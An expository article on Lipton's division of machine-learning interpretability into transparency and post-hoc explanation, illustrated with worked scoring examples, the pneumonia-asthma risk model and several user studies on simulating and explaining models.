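# Transparency and post-hoc explanation as rival definitions of model interpretability

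## The 2016 division between transparent and explained models

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which people can understand a model and its outputs. A person may understand how a model works, step by step, or may have some useful information about why it gave a particular output without knowing how it works. In 2016 Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, called the first transparency and the second post-hoc explanation, and treated them as competing definitions of interpretability. Surveys of the field still use Lipton's terms, though often with altered meanings, and researchers who study the inner workings of trained neural networks have since made the two notions harder to distinguish.

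### Trained models and the demand for more than accuracy

A model here is a procedure that turns an input into a prediction. A programmer chooses the procedure's general form, and a training algorithm sets the numbers left open, called weights or parameters, by adjusting them until the predictions fit a large collection of examples with known answers. Researchers call this supervised learning. For instance, a model trained on the records of past patients and their diagnoses can predict a diagnosis for a new patient.

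Three families of model come up constantly in arguments about interpretability. A linear model multiplies each input variable by its own weight and adds up the results; logistic regression, the usual version for yes-or-no questions, then converts the sum into a probability. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, each about one input variable, and the answers lead down the branches to a prediction. A neural network chains together many small weighted sums. Each unit in the network adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple rule such as replacing any negative total with zero, and passes the result to units in the next layer. The numbers that the network computes along the way for a given input are its activations. A network with many layers is a deep network. (Statisticians often call an input variable a "feature". Researchers who study language models use the same word for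 a pattern of activations that stands for something.)

The standard test of a trained model is its accuracy on examples that the training algorithm never used. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), the magazine version of Lipton's 2016 paper, gives a simple case where this test falls short. Suppose that basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of photographs. An image classifier trained on part of the set might label every orange object a basketball. It would also do well on the held-back photographs, since they come from the same set, so the test would not reveal that the classifier mislabels oranges.

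Lipton wrote the original paper for a workshop on human interpretability at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), complaining that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the word. After reviewing the literature, Lipton concluded that the term was ill-defined, not just missing a written definition, and that claims about it only looked scientific. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), another paper at the workshop, argued for explaining any model from the outside, whatever its internal form. This is a different idea of interpretability from the one that makes people prefer simple models.

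People wanted different things from interpretability as well. Lipton traced the demand to a mismatch between what training optimises, which is usually just low error on the examples, and what people need from a model in use. Five motives recur in the literature Lipton reviewed:

- **Trust.** Police may rely on a model to forecast crime rates accurately and still not rely on it to allow for racial bias in its training data. If trust means nothing more than confidence in good predictions, then a record of accuracy supplies it and interpretability has no work to do.
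- **Causality.** Researchers hope to find hypotheses about causes in a model that has learned only associations.
- **Transferability.** A model may meet conditions unlike those of its training, as with a pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a lower risk of death, probably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. People also change their behaviour in response to a model: borrowers can raise a credit score by asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same.
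- **Informativeness.** A human decision-maker may want more from the model than its output, such as similar past cases.
- **Fair decisions.** Accuracy figures give little assurance that a model used in bail decisions treats racial groups acceptably.

Not all of these motives require a transparent model. A doctor who wants to see similar past cases can get them from a model that nobody understands, but a court that wants to know whether race affected a score has a stronger reason to examine how the model works.

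### Three kinds of transparency

A model is transparent if a person can understand how it works. The term "black box" usually means an opaque model, the opposite of a transparent one. Lipton applied the idea of transparency to the whole model, its individual parts, and the algorithm that trained it.

Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person should be able to take the input data and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the prediction. Lipton noticed that this splits into two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for one prediction, because the two can differ greatly. A full decision tree twenty questions deep has over a million endpoints, too many for anyone to survey, but a single prediction takes only twenty answers. The work can also vary between inputs to the same tree. In *Assessing the Local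 Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted every comparison and memory lookup in a small example tree and found that one input needed 17 operations and another 32.

Lipton admitted that a reasonable time is subjective, but human patience and memory are limited enough to keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. Because of these limits, no family of models is simulatable at every size. A rule list can have thousands of rules and a linear model a million variables, and a compact neural network could be easier to work through than either.

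Decomposability requires every input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A branching point in a decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model might represent how strongly one variable is associated with the outcome. Models built on anonymous or heavily processed variables do not qualify, because their inputs lack an intuitive meaning. Lipton cautioned that weights that seem easy to interpret can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency, since people in those groups may be both more likely to be vaccinated and more likely to fall ill.

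Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns training. For a linear model, mathematicians can describe the error surface (the total error as a function of the weights) and prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even for data not yet collected. This gives some assurance to an organisation that must retrain a model automatically as new data arrive. Deep learning's optimisation methods worked very well, but nobody could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

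This third kind is narrower than the other two, since someone can know exactly how the weights were chosen and still have no idea why a patient received a high score. In *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an April 2015 essay for the data-science site KDnuggets and the forerunner of the paper, Lipton had already conceded that people outside the research community who ask for interpretability generally want to understand the model and care little about the algorithm behind it.

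### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

A post-hoc explanation is information drawn from a trained model, and it need not show how the model works. Post-hoc methods leave the model unchanged, so an engineer can train the most accurate model available, however opaque, and look for explanations afterwards. Lipton sorted these methods into four groups.

Lipton describes an example of text explanations from Krening and colleagues, who trained one model to choose actions and a second to turn the first model's internal state into a verbal account of strategy. They trained the second model to produce accounts like those human players had given, so its sentences could be plausible and still misdescribe the first model's decisions.

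Visualisation shows what a network has learned in pictures. Mordvintsev and colleagues altered images to strengthen chosen activations in an image classifier, and dog faces appeared all over them, probably because the training images included so many animals. Other methods plot activations on a plane so that inputs with similar activations tend to appear close together.

Local explanations describe a model's behaviour near one input. A saliency map marks the pixels in an image that would most affect the output if changed. The map holds only for that image, and Lipton warned that moving a single pixel may yield a very different one. Another local method fits a simple model to an opaque one near a single case, then interprets the simple model instead.

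Explanation by example shows which known cases the model treats as most like a new one, usually by comparing activations. Doctors do something similar when they cite case studies to support a treatment.

Lipton remarked that if humans are interpretable at all, it is in this post-hoc sense. None of the three kinds of transparency applies to them. People give reasons for their decisions, but the process that produces the reasons may be separate from the one that produced the decisions.

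It is hard to tell a good explanation from a bad one with these methods. Researchers later called the missing quality faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. The October 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, in *Communications of the ACM*, objects that work on text and images had focused on the form and appeal of explanations without a rigorous standard of correctness. Some researchers had simply asked people which explanations they preferred.

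The versions also differ on how firm the main division is. The 2016 text calls it useful for organising the subject but "not absolute", because some post-hoc techniques are meant to establish what particular weights signify, an aim that belongs under transparency. Both 2018 magazine versions omit this qualification and allow for overlap only by saying that techniques fall "broadly" into two groups. The omission may be just an editorial cut, but it matters because the research later called mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers trained networks into algorithms that people can understand, falls in the overlap that the 2016 text acknowledged.

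### One score worked three ways

Lipton's best-known conclusion is that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks. An invented example shows how far this is true. Suppose a clinic scores patients for diabetes risk from three variables: body mass index (BMI), fasting blood glucose in millimoles per litre, and weekly hours of exercise.

score = 0.1 × BMI + 0.5 × glucose − 0.2 × exercise − 6

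A patient with a BMI of 30, a glucose reading of 6 and four hours of exercise gets a score of 3 + 3 − 0.8 − 6 = −0.8, which logistic regression converts into a probability of about 31%. The model is simulatable because calculating the score takes only three multiplications and three additions. It is also decomposable because each extra millimole of glucose adds 0.5 to the score for every patient. If this patient gave up exercise, the score would rise to zero and the probability to 50%.

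If the clinic adds variables until there are 5,000, the model keeps the same form but is no longer simulatable. One prediction takes 10,000 operations, which is nearly fourteen hours of work on a calculator at five seconds each. With a million variables, a number the KDnuggets essay mentions in connection with genomics, it would take almost four months without sleep.

Decomposability suffers as well, because the weights of overlapping variables can be misleading. Imagine that two of the 5,000 variables are glucose readings from two machines that always agree. Weights of 0.5 and 0 on the two readings give the same predictions as weights of 0.25 and 0.25, or of 1.5 and −1. A doctor who read the last pair literally would conclude that a high reading on the second machine protects against diabetes. Real variables seldom agree perfectly, but thousands of medical measurements overlap a great deal.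 Lipton's essay notes that training shifts weight towards the more predictive of two related variables, and that one that ought to raise the risk can end up with a negative weight.

The example of the two machines also shows that the unique solution Lipton offers as the mark of algorithmic transparency exists only under certain conditions. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit the data equally well here, so there is no unique solution. The same thing happens in ordinary least-squares regression whenever there are more variables than patients. Statisticians can restore uniqueness by penalizing the squares of the weights, which would divide the weight evenly between the two machines. The training procedure is still far better understood than a neural network's, but proving that the solution is unique requires either enough varied data or the penalty.

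The third model is a small neural network on the original three variables, with two hidden units between input and output:

first unit = 0.1 × BMI + 0.5 × glucose − 0.5 × exercise − 3, or zero if that is negative

second unit = −0.1 × BMI + 1 × glucose + 0.25 × exercise − 5, or zero if that is negative

score = 1.5 × first unit + 2 × second unit − 2

For the same patient, the first unit comes to 1 and the second to −1, which the rule turns into zero, so the score is −0.5. This takes 18 operations, including the two checks for negative totals, so a person can easily simulate the network by hand. Its parts are harder to understand. The second unit rises with glucose and exercise and falls with BMI, and such a quantity has no obvious clinical name. The score also responds unevenly to small changes in the input. If the patient's glucose goes from 6 to 7, the score rises by 0.75, but from 7 to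 8 it rises by 2.75, because the second unit's total becomes positive.

| | Three-variable score | 5,000-variable score | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, including constants | 4 | 5,001 | 11 |
| Operations for one prediction | 6 | 10,000 | 18 |
| Simulatable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Decomposable | Yes | Doubtful, if variables overlap | No |
| Algorithmically transparent | Yes | Yes, with enough data or a penalty | No |

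Slack and colleagues tested something close to the first and third columns on people. They asked 1,000 online participants to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, using step-by-step forms for the arithmetic. Participants then had to give the new output after a slight change to the input, this time without blank forms for redoing the sums. The models had two to five input variables; the researchers dropped a ten-variable version after a pilot study showed how long people took. They analysed the 930 participants who passed a basic addition check and said they had tried throughout. Guessing would have been right half the time on either task.

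| Correct answers out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working through the model | 717 | 592 | 556 |
| After a small change to the input | 719 | 579 | 499 |
| Both | 594 | 425 | 337 |

On the first task, the gap between logistic regression and the network is small enough to be due to chance. This favours Lipton, because people could run one small model about as well as the other. On the second task, participants did no better than guessing on the network but significantly better on the logistic regression. They also consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. The study had no linear models or trees of that size, so it could not show whether the length of the calculation or the type of model caused the failures. Either way, a 5,000-variable score is far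 too long for people to work through.

The claim is therefore true as worded. The linear model in the middle column of the first table is less simulatable than the compact network in the third, which is enough to show that linear models are not *strictly* more interpretable. This result is weaker than it may sound. Given the same few variables, the linear model does at least as well as the network on every criterion and better on two. The networks people worry about also have millions or billions of weights, so they lack the compact network's advantage.

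Lipton's second, more practical argument is that linear models often need variables built by experts to match the accuracy of deep networks, which usually work on raw data, such as a series of measurements from a patient's bedside. These variables can be so heavily processed that their weights mean little. Lipton cites his own work with David Kale and Randall Wetzel on clinical time series, in which linear models could approach a neural network's performance only with such hand-built variables. He describes the choice as a trade-off between the greater algorithmic transparency of linear models and the greater decomposability of deep networks. This overstates the networks' advantage by his own definition of decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation for every input, weight and calculation. A deep network on raw data meets only the requirement about inputs.

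### Two warnings

Lipton ended by advising researchers to define interpretability before calling a model interpretable. If they claim that the model is transparent, they can show it directly. If their claim concerns post-hoc explanation, they should state what the explanation is for and give evidence that it serves that purpose.

Lipton first warned that insisting on transparency can make models less capable. Some arguments against black boxes, if accepted, would rule out any model able to match or surpass people at complex tasks. Developers who choose transparent models to win doctors' trust may end up with worse health care. Lipton did not oppose choosing transparency, but wanted the decision to rest on more than an institution's dislike of new methods.

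For tabular data, choosing a transparent model now seems to sacrifice less accuracy than this suggests. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their own study ran sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and found a different drawback, longer computing time. An algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree took up to about a hundred times as long to train as the standard method, and its trees were much sparser but no more accurate. Since all of these datasets are tables, the results don't address Lipton's worry for images and language, where no small tree is available as an alternative.

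Lipton's second warning was that developers who tune a method until users find its explanations satisfying may end up, deliberately or not, with explanations that are plausible but misleading. He compared this to university admissions in the United States, where journalists and social scientists had shown that decisions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. An applicant given such a false reason could not tell from the reason alone that it was false. By definition, a post-hoc explanation need not show how the model works, so the fact that users find it satisfying is not evidence that it is faithful to the model.

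### How later surveys changed the terms

Researchers quickly took up Lipton's vocabulary, and some have kept his definitions. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) repeats his three levels and applies algorithmic transparency to the training algorithm, as he did. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) turns two of his definitions into design requirements: a biologist must be able to carry out the computation for one example in reasonable time, and every split in the tree must correspond to something meaningful, such as a specific sequence pattern. In other papers, the meanings of all three terms have shifted.

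Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) made the largest change to this division in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions. They expanded the post-hoc groups from four to six by adding explanation by simplification, which builds a simpler stand-in for the model, and feature relevance, which scores the influence of each input variable. They also arranged Lipton's three kinds of transparency as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent.

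Lipton's definitions don't imply this order, and the small network above is a counterexample because it is simulatable but neither decomposable nor algorithmically transparent. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues avoid the conflict through their classification. They accept that a single-unit network is simulatable, but their summary table lists multi-layer networks of any size as having none of the three kinds of transparency. That is hard to reconcile with the results from Slack and colleagues, in which 556 of 930 people correctly worked through a small multi-layer network.

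The same table shows how nesting changes the concepts. It classifies a linear regression as simulatable when its variables are few and readable, decomposable when there are too many to take in at once, and algorithmically transparent when it can be analyzed only with mathematical tools. Lipton used the three concepts to ask separate questions about the whole model, its parts and its training. The table uses them to sort models by size, so algorithmic transparency becomes the category for models too large to be simulatable or decomposable.

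The meaning of algorithmic transparency has also changed. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define it as a user's ability to understand how the model gets from its input to its output, but they illustrate it with the error surface, which belongs to training. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, also mix prediction with training. Their example of an algorithmically transparent model is nearest neighbours, which gives a new case the label of the most similar stored case. This is a procedure for making predictions, and it involves hardly any training. Yet when they explain why neural networks are not algorithmically transparent, they cite the loss function and the approximate solution, which concern training. They also say that the distinction between transparent and opaque models is not binary.

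By 2026 some definitions of algorithmic transparency no longer mentioned the training procedure. Billa and colleagues call a model algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. Read literally, this includes every neural network whose weights are public, since each step is a known multiplication, addition or comparison. They plainly do not intend that, and they apply the label only to nearest neighbours and to naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. But to exclude large networks, the definition must also require that the process be *understandable*, which is what simulatability and decomposability were supposed to determine. This problem does not arise in Lipton's version, because whether training provably reaches a unique solution is separate from whether anyone can follow the result. Billa and colleagues also place linear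 regression under decomposability, although Lipton used it as an example of algorithmic transparency.

Sources also disagree about which level of transparency includes the others. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) lists simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency in that order and adds that each level includes the characteristics of the one before. Taken literally, this means an algorithmically transparent model must also be simulatable, which is the reverse of what Barredo Arrieta and colleagues propose.

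Decomposability has acquired a second, purely mathematical meaning. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a model is decomposable if its output is a sum or other composition of contributions from individual input variables or their interactions. The survey distinguishes this from interpretability because some models can be split into components that nobody can understand. Such a model would not be decomposable in Lipton's sense.

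Simulatability has changed meaning the most, moving from the transparency side of the 2016 division to the post-hoc side. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a usage, common in research on explanations, in which the word means how well someone can predict a model's outputs after receiving its explanations. Human volunteers made the predictions in early studies, and language models now often take their place. Simulatability in this sense tests post-hoc explanations, so an opaque model can pass if its explanations are informative enough. Lipton used the word for a person's ability to carry out the model's own calculation from its weights. Under the newer usage, the person may never see the weights and can predict correctly as easily by guessing well about the task as by understanding the model.

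## Pneumonia-risk models that are transparent by design

Lipton's example of a model that gave asthma patients a lower risk of dying from pneumonia comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), a study whose aim was transparency. Doctors could read its risk model one term at a time, and the asthma pattern was among the things they read in it. The model is a good test of Lipton's scheme because it is clearly transparent in one of his three senses and much less clearly in the other two.

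### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models they trained. On one dataset a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing gives 0.5.)

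Alongside the networks, the researchers had trained a less accurate system of readable rules. According to one of these rules, a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The researchers decided against the networks because of this finding.

The rule accurately described the records. Hospitals usually put asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight into intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana noted in the lecture slides *Transparent ML* (2017) that they also tended to seek care sooner.

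The same rule was dangerous for triage. A hospital that followed the model would send asthmatic patients home as low-risk cases, withdrawing the treatment that had kept their death rate low. The usual accuracy test could not reveal this danger because the patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says such a model is correct for health insurers, who can assume patients will get the usual care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

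The networks had almost certainly learned the pattern too. The researchers knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received prompt and aggressive care, for instance, a network might treat pregnancy as protective. The researchers used logistic regression instead. Its weight on asthma was also negative, but anyone could see and change it.

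### A sum of curves

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a type of model that they hoped would be both accurate and readable. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up separate contributions from the input variables, as a linear model does, but replaces each weight with a curve. Their version, which they call GA2M, also includes some terms for pairs of variables:

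g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g turns this probability into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which serve as the risk score. The constant β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one variable, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of variables. Logistic regression is the special case in which every fⱼ is a straight line and there are no fᵢⱼ terms.

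A doctor sees each single-variable term as a graph of its contribution to the score against the variable's value. The curve for age stays at about −0.25 until 50, reaches zero at around 70, climbs to about +0.35 by 86 and then levels off. Each pair of variables appears as a heat map. The heat map for age and cancer shows risk rising with age among patients without cancer but falling with age among those with it, a pattern that two separate curves could not show.

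The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and describes each with 46 variables. Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They first fitted a curve for each variable, then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs of variables by how much of the remaining error each pair could explain. They kept ten pairs, which gave the finished model 56 terms. They also ran the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

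| AUC | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM (curves only) | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M (curves and pairs) | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The differences on pneumonia are small, and the comparison includes no neural network. The 1990s network had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on this dataset, which would put it roughly level with GA2M. Much of GA2M's advantage over logistic regression seems to come from its curves. The logistic regression used bands that doctors had chosen for each continuous variable, such as ages 40 to 54, and GA2M's score fell by about 0.01 when it used the same bands. Researchers dispute how far such results generalise, but in this case transparency reduced accuracy little, if at all.

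### Repairing the model

The graph for asthma immediately showed the old pattern, in which asthma lowered the risk score. Caruana and colleagues write that doctors can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Deletion is simple because each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not raise or lower predictions overall.

After deletion, the model treats an asthmatic patient like an otherwise similar patient without asthma, which is still too optimistic if asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous. Redrawing can correct for this, but someone has to decide how high the new line should go. That decision has to rest on medical judgement, because the records contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive treatment and, as Caruana noted in his 2017 slides, collecting the missing data would be unethical. Retraining without the asthma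 variable would be worse than either repair, because the curves for related variables could shift and bring back part of the pattern.

The graphs also revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more aggressive care was again the reason. According to the abstract of *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nobody had noticed these patterns because the old rule-based system had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, although the neural network had probably learned the patterns.

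### Which kinds of transparency the model has

The model does well on decomposability, since a doctor would recognise nearly all its inputs and each term has its own graph. But some inputs don't mean what their names suggest. Heart rate, for example, is zero for 91% of the patients, because whoever compiled the records entered zero when the rate was normal or hadn't been measured. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the curve in that range has no data behind it. The graph made this visible, but a doctor who knew only the variable's name would have misinterpreted the input.

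*BAM* (2026), which reviews recent additive models, notes that their curves can take any shape and may be difficult to interpret on their own. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024), the number of kinks in a curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in how much mental effort people said it required. These ratings don't establish how often people misread a jagged curve.

It is less clear whether the pneumonia model is simulatable. To score one patient by hand, a doctor would read 46 curves and ten heat maps and add 56 numbers to the baseline, for a total of 112 operations. That is slightly more than the 100 or so beyond which Slack and colleagues thought people might struggle. At five seconds per operation, scoring would take about nine minutes, and the result would be approximate because the values are read off graphs. The readmission model has 4,456 terms and would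 take over twelve hours at the same rate. Caruana and colleagues still call that model intelligible because usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient and a doctor can look at the largest first. Their argument relies on decomposability, since nobody could work out the full prediction by hand. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) likewise uses the pneumonia model as an example of a "modular" model, a class it describes as harder to understand than simulatable models.

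The last step, converting the score to a probability, also makes the model harder to interpret. The baseline score is about −2.2, or a 10% risk of death, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point. Suppose that it adds exactly one and that everything except age and temperature contributes nothing. The fever then raises a 45-year-old's risk from 8% to 19% and an 86-year-old's from 14% to 30%. The graph shows the same one-point rise for both patients, but the risk increases by 11 percentage points for the younger patient and 16 for the older.

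This difficulty also affects logistic regression. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) gave 36 people with relevant skills the weights of small logistic regressions and found that they could not reliably reproduce the models' behaviour. The researchers then replaced the final conversion from score to probability with a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%. Between those limits, each point of score adds about 19 percentage points for every patient. People answered much more accurately with this version, and it ranked cases in public credit and bankruptcy data nearly as well as the original. The method works on any additive model without pairwise terms, so it would suit the pneumonia curves but not the heat maps.

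Two additive models can look the same to a doctor but differ in algorithmic transparency, which depends on how the modeller fits the curves. Caruana and colleagues built their curves from many small decision trees, repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results. They do not prove that this procedure gives a unique solution. They also tried smooth curves called splines, which have a tidier mathematical theory, but these missed detail and were only about as accurate as logistic regression. *BAM* mentions a more recent method with a convex objective, which means that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

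### A weight that changes sign

Lipton's flu example showed that a weight can be positive or negative depending on which other variables are in the model. The asthma rule lends itself to a version with numbers. Imagine 10,000 pneumonia patients whose hospitals send most asthmatics to intensive care and few of the others:

| Invented patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, intensive care | 900 | 72 | 8% |
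| Asthma, ordinary care | 100 | 16 | 16% |
| No asthma, intensive care | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| No asthma, ordinary care | 8,100 | 972 | 12% |

Altogether 8.8% of the asthmatic patients died and 11.2% of the others. A linear model with asthma as its only variable gives

risk = 11.2% − 2.4% × asthma

With intensive care as a second variable, it becomes

risk = 12% + 4% × asthma − 8% × intensive care

The weight on asthma has gone from −2.4 to +4, although the patients are the same and each model fits its groups exactly. Logistic regression would give the same signs. Both weights are correct, because the first compares asthmatics with other patients under each group's usual care, and the second compares them under the same care.

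This weakens decomposability, because an explanation of the asthma weight has to include which other variables are in the model, and perhaps which are missing. A doctor can still rely on the weight to describe the calculation, since the first model does subtract 2.4 points for asthma, but cannot learn from it what asthma does to patients. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that their own curves would change if someone added or removed variables and retrained the model.

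Adding the right variable doesn't always fix the problem. In the invented hospital, a doctor could set the intensive-care variable to zero for a new patient with asthma and get the correct untreated risk of 16%. But patients in intensive care at a real hospital are often sicker in ways the records leave out, so the second set of weights could be misleading too.

### Testing simulatability on people

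So far the verdict on simulatability has rested on counting operations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured it in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The researchers varied whether the model used two of these facts or all eight, and whether participants could see its weights. The smaller model was

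price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The larger model used these numbers and added weights for the other six facts. For ordinary apartments, the two models gave the same predictions when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so only the presentation differed between groups.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and estimated the true selling price. A comparison group worked without a model. People who saw the weights of the two-variable model guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. The eight-variable model needs only eight multiplications and eight additions, so it is easily simulatable by Lipton's definition, yet showing its weights seems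 to have made its predictions harder to guess. People may have been confused by the weight on the total number of rooms, which was negative because bedrooms and bathrooms already accounted for most of the value of extra rooms.

Being better able to simulate a model did not help people make better decisions. For ordinary apartments, they followed the clear two-variable model no more closely than the hidden eight-variable one, although they would have done better to copy the model's predictions than to adjust them.

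The researchers also included apartments that the model was bound to overprice. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the formula valued it at $1,516,000, including over $1 million for the bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who could not, though they might have been expected to catch the error more easily.

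| Experiment | People | Set-up | Effect of visible weights on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the effect to information overload, arguing that people who were busy with the weights overlooked the strange apartment. The last two experiments support this, since the harm disappeared when people had already thought about the apartment themselves or when a message drew attention to it. The evidence covers only one kind of model, one task and members of the public, so doctors reading a pneumonia score might behave differently.

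The researchers had designed the trick apartments after seeing from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms. Seeing how the model worked therefore helped people who examined it as a whole but hindered those who used it case by case. The asthma rule fits this pattern, because researchers found it while inspecting a model before deployment. The experiments are a reason to inspect models carefully in advance, and perhaps to hide the weights from users until they ask.

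Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to measure decomposability as well. In their online survey, 334 people each answered four multiple-choice questions on simulatability and four on decomposability. For simulatability, respondents might see a formula with values for its variables and choose the option closest to its output. For decomposability, they judged how a formula behaves as one variable moves through a range, for example whether it stays bounded.

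The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence in them, and fitted a linear formula to the results:

interpretability = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

Size counts every variable, constant and operation. Under this formula, adding another weighted variable to a sum lowers the score by 1.8 points, while taking the cosine of an existing variable lowers it by 4.1. The kind of operation therefore matters as well as the number, and a simple count of operations misses this. The formula explains about half of the variation in 73 groups of answers, which is a moderate fit.

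The survey is weaker evidence about decomposability than its design suggests. The researchers assumed that the two kinds of question were equally good measures and pooled them, so the fitted formula cannot show where they differ. The test formulas also used anonymous variables such as x₁ and x₂, which Lipton's definition excludes. The questions tested whether people could follow the mathematics of one part of a formula, which is only a fraction of what he asked for.

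### Prediction as a test of explanations

In the apartment experiments, people who could not see the model's weights also guessed its predictions, and the researchers scored their guesses in the same way. These guesses measure simulatability in its newer sense, a person's ability to predict a model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, took the idea of testing this ability from Doshi-Velez and Kim and used it to assess whether explanations of neural networks are useful.

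Hase and Bansal ran two tests. In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In counterfactual simulation, students saw an input and the model's output, and predicted its output for an altered version of the input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. In both tests, any improvement should come from the explanations. Hase and Bansal also included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions, so students could not succeed just by knowing the right answer.

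The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from census records whether someone earned over $50,000. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one case.
- Anchor gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction.
- Prototype shows the most similar known case.
- Decision Boundary shows a short series of edits that would reverse the prediction.
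- Composite combines the other four.

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 32 students. Two results were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the census task by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71% without explanations, and Prototype raised it by 9.5 points on the counterfactual test, from about 63%. Since they made twenty such comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The margins of error were also wide, so the study does not show that the other methods fail.

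The Prototype result is also doubtful evidence for post-hoc explanation. Hase and Bansal's Prototype method is a neural network that chooses a class by finding the closest stored case, so the case it displays is part of its computation. LIME on tabular data is therefore the only clear success for an explanation added to a finished model.

Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions on the counterfactual test. Composite explanations were among the best rated in both tasks but produced no clear improvement in either. This supports Lipton's worry about methods that developers tune until users are satisfied.

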